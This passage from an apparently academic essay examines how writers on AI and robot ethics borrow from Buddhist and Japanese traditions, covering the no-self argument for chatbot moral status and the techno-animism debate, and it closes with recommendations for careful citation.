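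Taking only the tradition's arguments avoids this, but the tradition then gives the conclusion less support than its admirers may have hoped. For example, Ikeda claims that all living beings are related, but Darwin's theory supports this without karma. A conservationist who accepts evolution gets no further evidence of kinship from rebirth unless she also believes in rebirth.

A writer might answer that a tradition can be an authority on some subjects and not on others. This is reasonable if the writer has a reason for the division other than agreeing with the tradition on some subjects and not on others. For example, monks who have spent decades observing their own minds may know better than most people whether experience requires a sense of self, so their reports deserve some weight on that question. Their reports deserve much less weight on whether a language model has experiences, because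 meditation does not let anyone observe another mind.

A writer may also avoid this problem by citing a tradition only to show that an assumption is optional. Rolston allows for this when he suggests that an Eastern model of nature might expose metaphysical assumptions in Western science. Gunkel's reply to the British robot principles has the same form. Suppose, for example, that a philosopher argues that nobody can wrong a chatbot because it has no lasting self to harm. Most Buddhists deny that human beings have a lasting self, yet they hold that human beings suffer and that it is wrong to hurt them. The philosopher therefore can't treat the need for a lasting self as obvious and has to argue for it.

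A tradition that rejects the idea of a lasting self shows that people can do without that idea, which is a real but limited contribution. The idea could still be true, just as germs existed before people believed in them. Even if it is false, that removes only one objection to a chatbot's moral status and provides no evidence that the chatbot suffers. David Hume also doubted that there is a lasting self, so one could make the same point without citing a non-Western tradition.

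Buddhism supplements Hume with evidence that large communities have combined this doubt with a demanding ethics for many centuries, which a thought experiment could not show. But the evidence depends on describing those communities accurately, so mistakes about Shinto matter even to someone who wants only a counterexample. *Techno-animism in Japan* presents its Japanese cases as "sites of theoretical experimentation". An inaccurate or even invented case can be used to experiment with ideas, but it is not evidence about Shinto.

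### Motives, insiders and double standards

A valid argument in a sutra is still valid if a philosopher went looking for it, as defenders of this kind of borrowing can point out. But when an author offers a tradition's agreement as evidence, how the author chose the tradition matters, just as it would matter if a pollster had interviewed only people whose answers she already knew.

Members of a tradition also read it selectively. Masahiro Mori, the roboticist, called the Heart Sutra his "deep, deep connection to Buddhism". In *The Metaphysical Can Opener* he interprets "our Eastern philosophy" as a hint that people with enough insight and creativity can make limitless kinds of robots. The Heart Sutra is one of the Perfection of Wisdom scriptures. Edward Conze, who spent much of his life studying these scriptures, thought they were meant for people who had withdrawn from society and considered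 them irrelevant to worldly problems in any age. Mori's use of them for engineering is about as selective as any American philosopher's reading of the tradition.

Every living religion changes through such readings, and both insiders and outsiders should be free to make them. But an insider's mistakes are more likely to be noticed, because insiders usually have to answer to other people who know the texts and care what happens to them. A Japanese Buddhist who claims that robots can become Buddhas can expect a priest from another school to disagree in public, while an American who makes the same claim in a journal of robot ethics may have no reader who could object. An outsider can reduce this difference by showing a draft to specialists.

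Being an insider doesn't settle a dispute either. Kureha mentions that when Robertson raised the subject of women's work in interviews with Japanese roboticists, some of them interrupted her and called it a Western way of thinking. A Japanese woman who raised the same question would have found it just as hard to get an answer. Being Japanese and an expert on robots doesn't entitle a roboticist to say which questions are Japanese.

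Overly strict standards could silence non-Western philosophy. Philosophers can cite Immanuel Kant on human dignity without being expected to accept his view that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. If a journal let authors quote Kant freely but demanded a history of Indian Buddhism from anyone who quoted Nāgārjuna, the founder of Madhyamaka, it would soon publish more about Kant and less about Nāgārjuna. The demand would also unfairly burden researchers in Asia. *Environmental Philosophy in Asia* (Droz et al., 2024) lists state censorship, language barriers and limited access to libraries among the problems they already face.

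Authors should cite thinkers from any tradition the way good scholars cite Kant. Those scholars attribute an argument to Kant and examine it, rather than writing that "the West" believes lying is always wrong. An author who attributes an idea to Nāgārjuna and explains his reasons for it has met the same standard, and doesn't need to defend everything Buddhists have taught. Further justification is needed only when the author claims that Buddhism, or the East, supports the same conclusion.

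### Two cases from the debate about AI

The 2025 essay in The Immanent Frame that applies Yogācāra Buddhism to large language models improves on appeals to "Eastern thought" by naming a specific school. Its advice to look at the conditions behind the technology concerns what AI does to people more than the welfare of AI. Sociologists of technology have long recommended the same thing, so the advice does not depend on Yogācāra. The school is also an awkward authority on physical things such as data centres, because its best-known teaching is that what people take for external objects are appearances in consciousness, although scholars disagree about how literally to understand this.

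Simonds does better in his 2023 article on the moral status of AI. He doesn't turn buddha-nature into universal sentience, although that would have suited anyone who wanted to include machines. His case for the sentience of plants and slime moulds goes against what most Indian and Tibetan Buddhists have held, but he bases it on how these organisms behave, so a reader who knows nothing about Buddhism can judge it. His argument about AI has dated because of its evidence, not because of how he uses the tradition.

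### Good practice

A writer who wants to learn from a tradition can easily avoid most of these problems. The first step is to name the school and the text, or for a custom, the place and the people. White and Katsuno do this in their study of the AIBO services, which describes one priest at one temple in 2018 and explains what he did without attributing it to an ancient animism that all Japanese people share. *Environmental Philosophy in Asia* similarly recommends that authors avoid categories such as "Asian" and "the West" and say exactly whom they mean by "we" and "they". It also asks anyone who calls a practice "immemorial" to give the evidence.

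"Buddhists believe that machines can be sentient" is wrong because Buddhists disagree about it. A writer can report the disagreement in a sentence or two by citing both the Dalai Lama's conditional yes and the Tricycle essay that compared ChatGPT to a lawn mower. This is less useful as an endorsement of the writer's conclusion, but it tells readers something about Buddhist thought.

Writers should also cite scholars who work within the tradition or in its languages, and not only the foreigners who introduced it to English readers. A philosopher who can't read Japanese could still learn from the English summary of Kureha's article that the usual account of Japanese robots is doubtful, and machine translation now makes the language less of an obstacle. Droz and her colleagues suggest that authors who haven't consulted the local literature should state this as a limitation. They also recommend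 working with researchers from other disciplines. For example, a historian could have told many philosophers that the idea of techno-animism is recent.

Finally, authors can say whether their conclusion would change if they removed the citation. If it would, they are relying on the tradition as an authority or as evidence, and should explain why it is reliable on this subject and what they think of its other conclusions. If it wouldn't, they can still cite the tradition to give credit. Someone who first learned from Nāgārjuna to doubt that there is a lasting self should say so, even though citing Hume would have supported the argument just as well.
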